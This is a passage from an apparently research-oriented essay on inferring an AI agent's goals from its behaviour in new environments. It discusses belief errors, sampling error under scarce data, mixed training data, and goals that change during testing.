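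An analyst who knows the AI's goal could therefore still predict the wrong treatment and suspect a missing goal. Bellot and colleagues show that, loosely speaking, observers can rule out more choices when the new condition was already common in the old environment. This favors testing new combinations of familiar conditions over completely unfamiliar conditions. Letting the agent practice in the new environment before the test can also correct its beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* judges an agent's behavior against both its internal beliefs and the true state of its environment. None of these methods guarantees that the analyst has the agent's beliefs right, so analysts may never be able to fully separate goal errors from planner errors.

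### Scarce data and changing agents

A reference predictor needs data from the new environment, which may be scarce. Suppose an analyst has 100 training observations spread over 20 new rooms and must estimate one probability per room. By the rule of thumb from the theory section, sampling error adds about 20/200, or 0.1 nats. This would hide a gap of 0.04 nats but barely affect one of 1.758 nats. When data are scarce, it is therefore better to choose changes for which the candidate goals imply very different behavior.

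Training on a mixture of old and new data also helps. In *WILDS*, replacing some of the old training examples with new ones required far fewer new examples than training on new examples alone. A mixed model may do slightly worse than a specialized one because it has to fit both environments, which again makes the gap too small. For a single road closure or policy change, though, even perfect data on individual choices come from only one environment, and no choice of predictor can make up for the missing repetitions.

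The agent may also learn during the test or change what it wants. An agent that visits the red object 50 times may become bored with it and start going to the blue one. A goal model fitted in the old environment would then fail even if it had been right at the start of the test.

To check for this, the analyst can mix old situations into the test and return to them at the end. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* gives a systematic version for data not designed this way. The method trains a classifier to tell old situations from new ones and gives most weight to those the classifier can't confidently assign to either. If a model's loss rises in these shared situations, the agent's responses have probably changed. If the loss rises only in situations that were rare or absent before, poor extrapolation is a better explanation.

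Researchers can keep a trained network from changing across tests by turning off learning and starting each test from an identical copy. People can't be reset, and if a participant behaves differently after returning to the old rooms, the cause could be a change in a goal, a belief or a habit. Practice in a new environment can correct an agent's beliefs, but it may also change its goals, so the analyst has to choose between testing the agent before it understands the environment and testing it after its goals may have changed.
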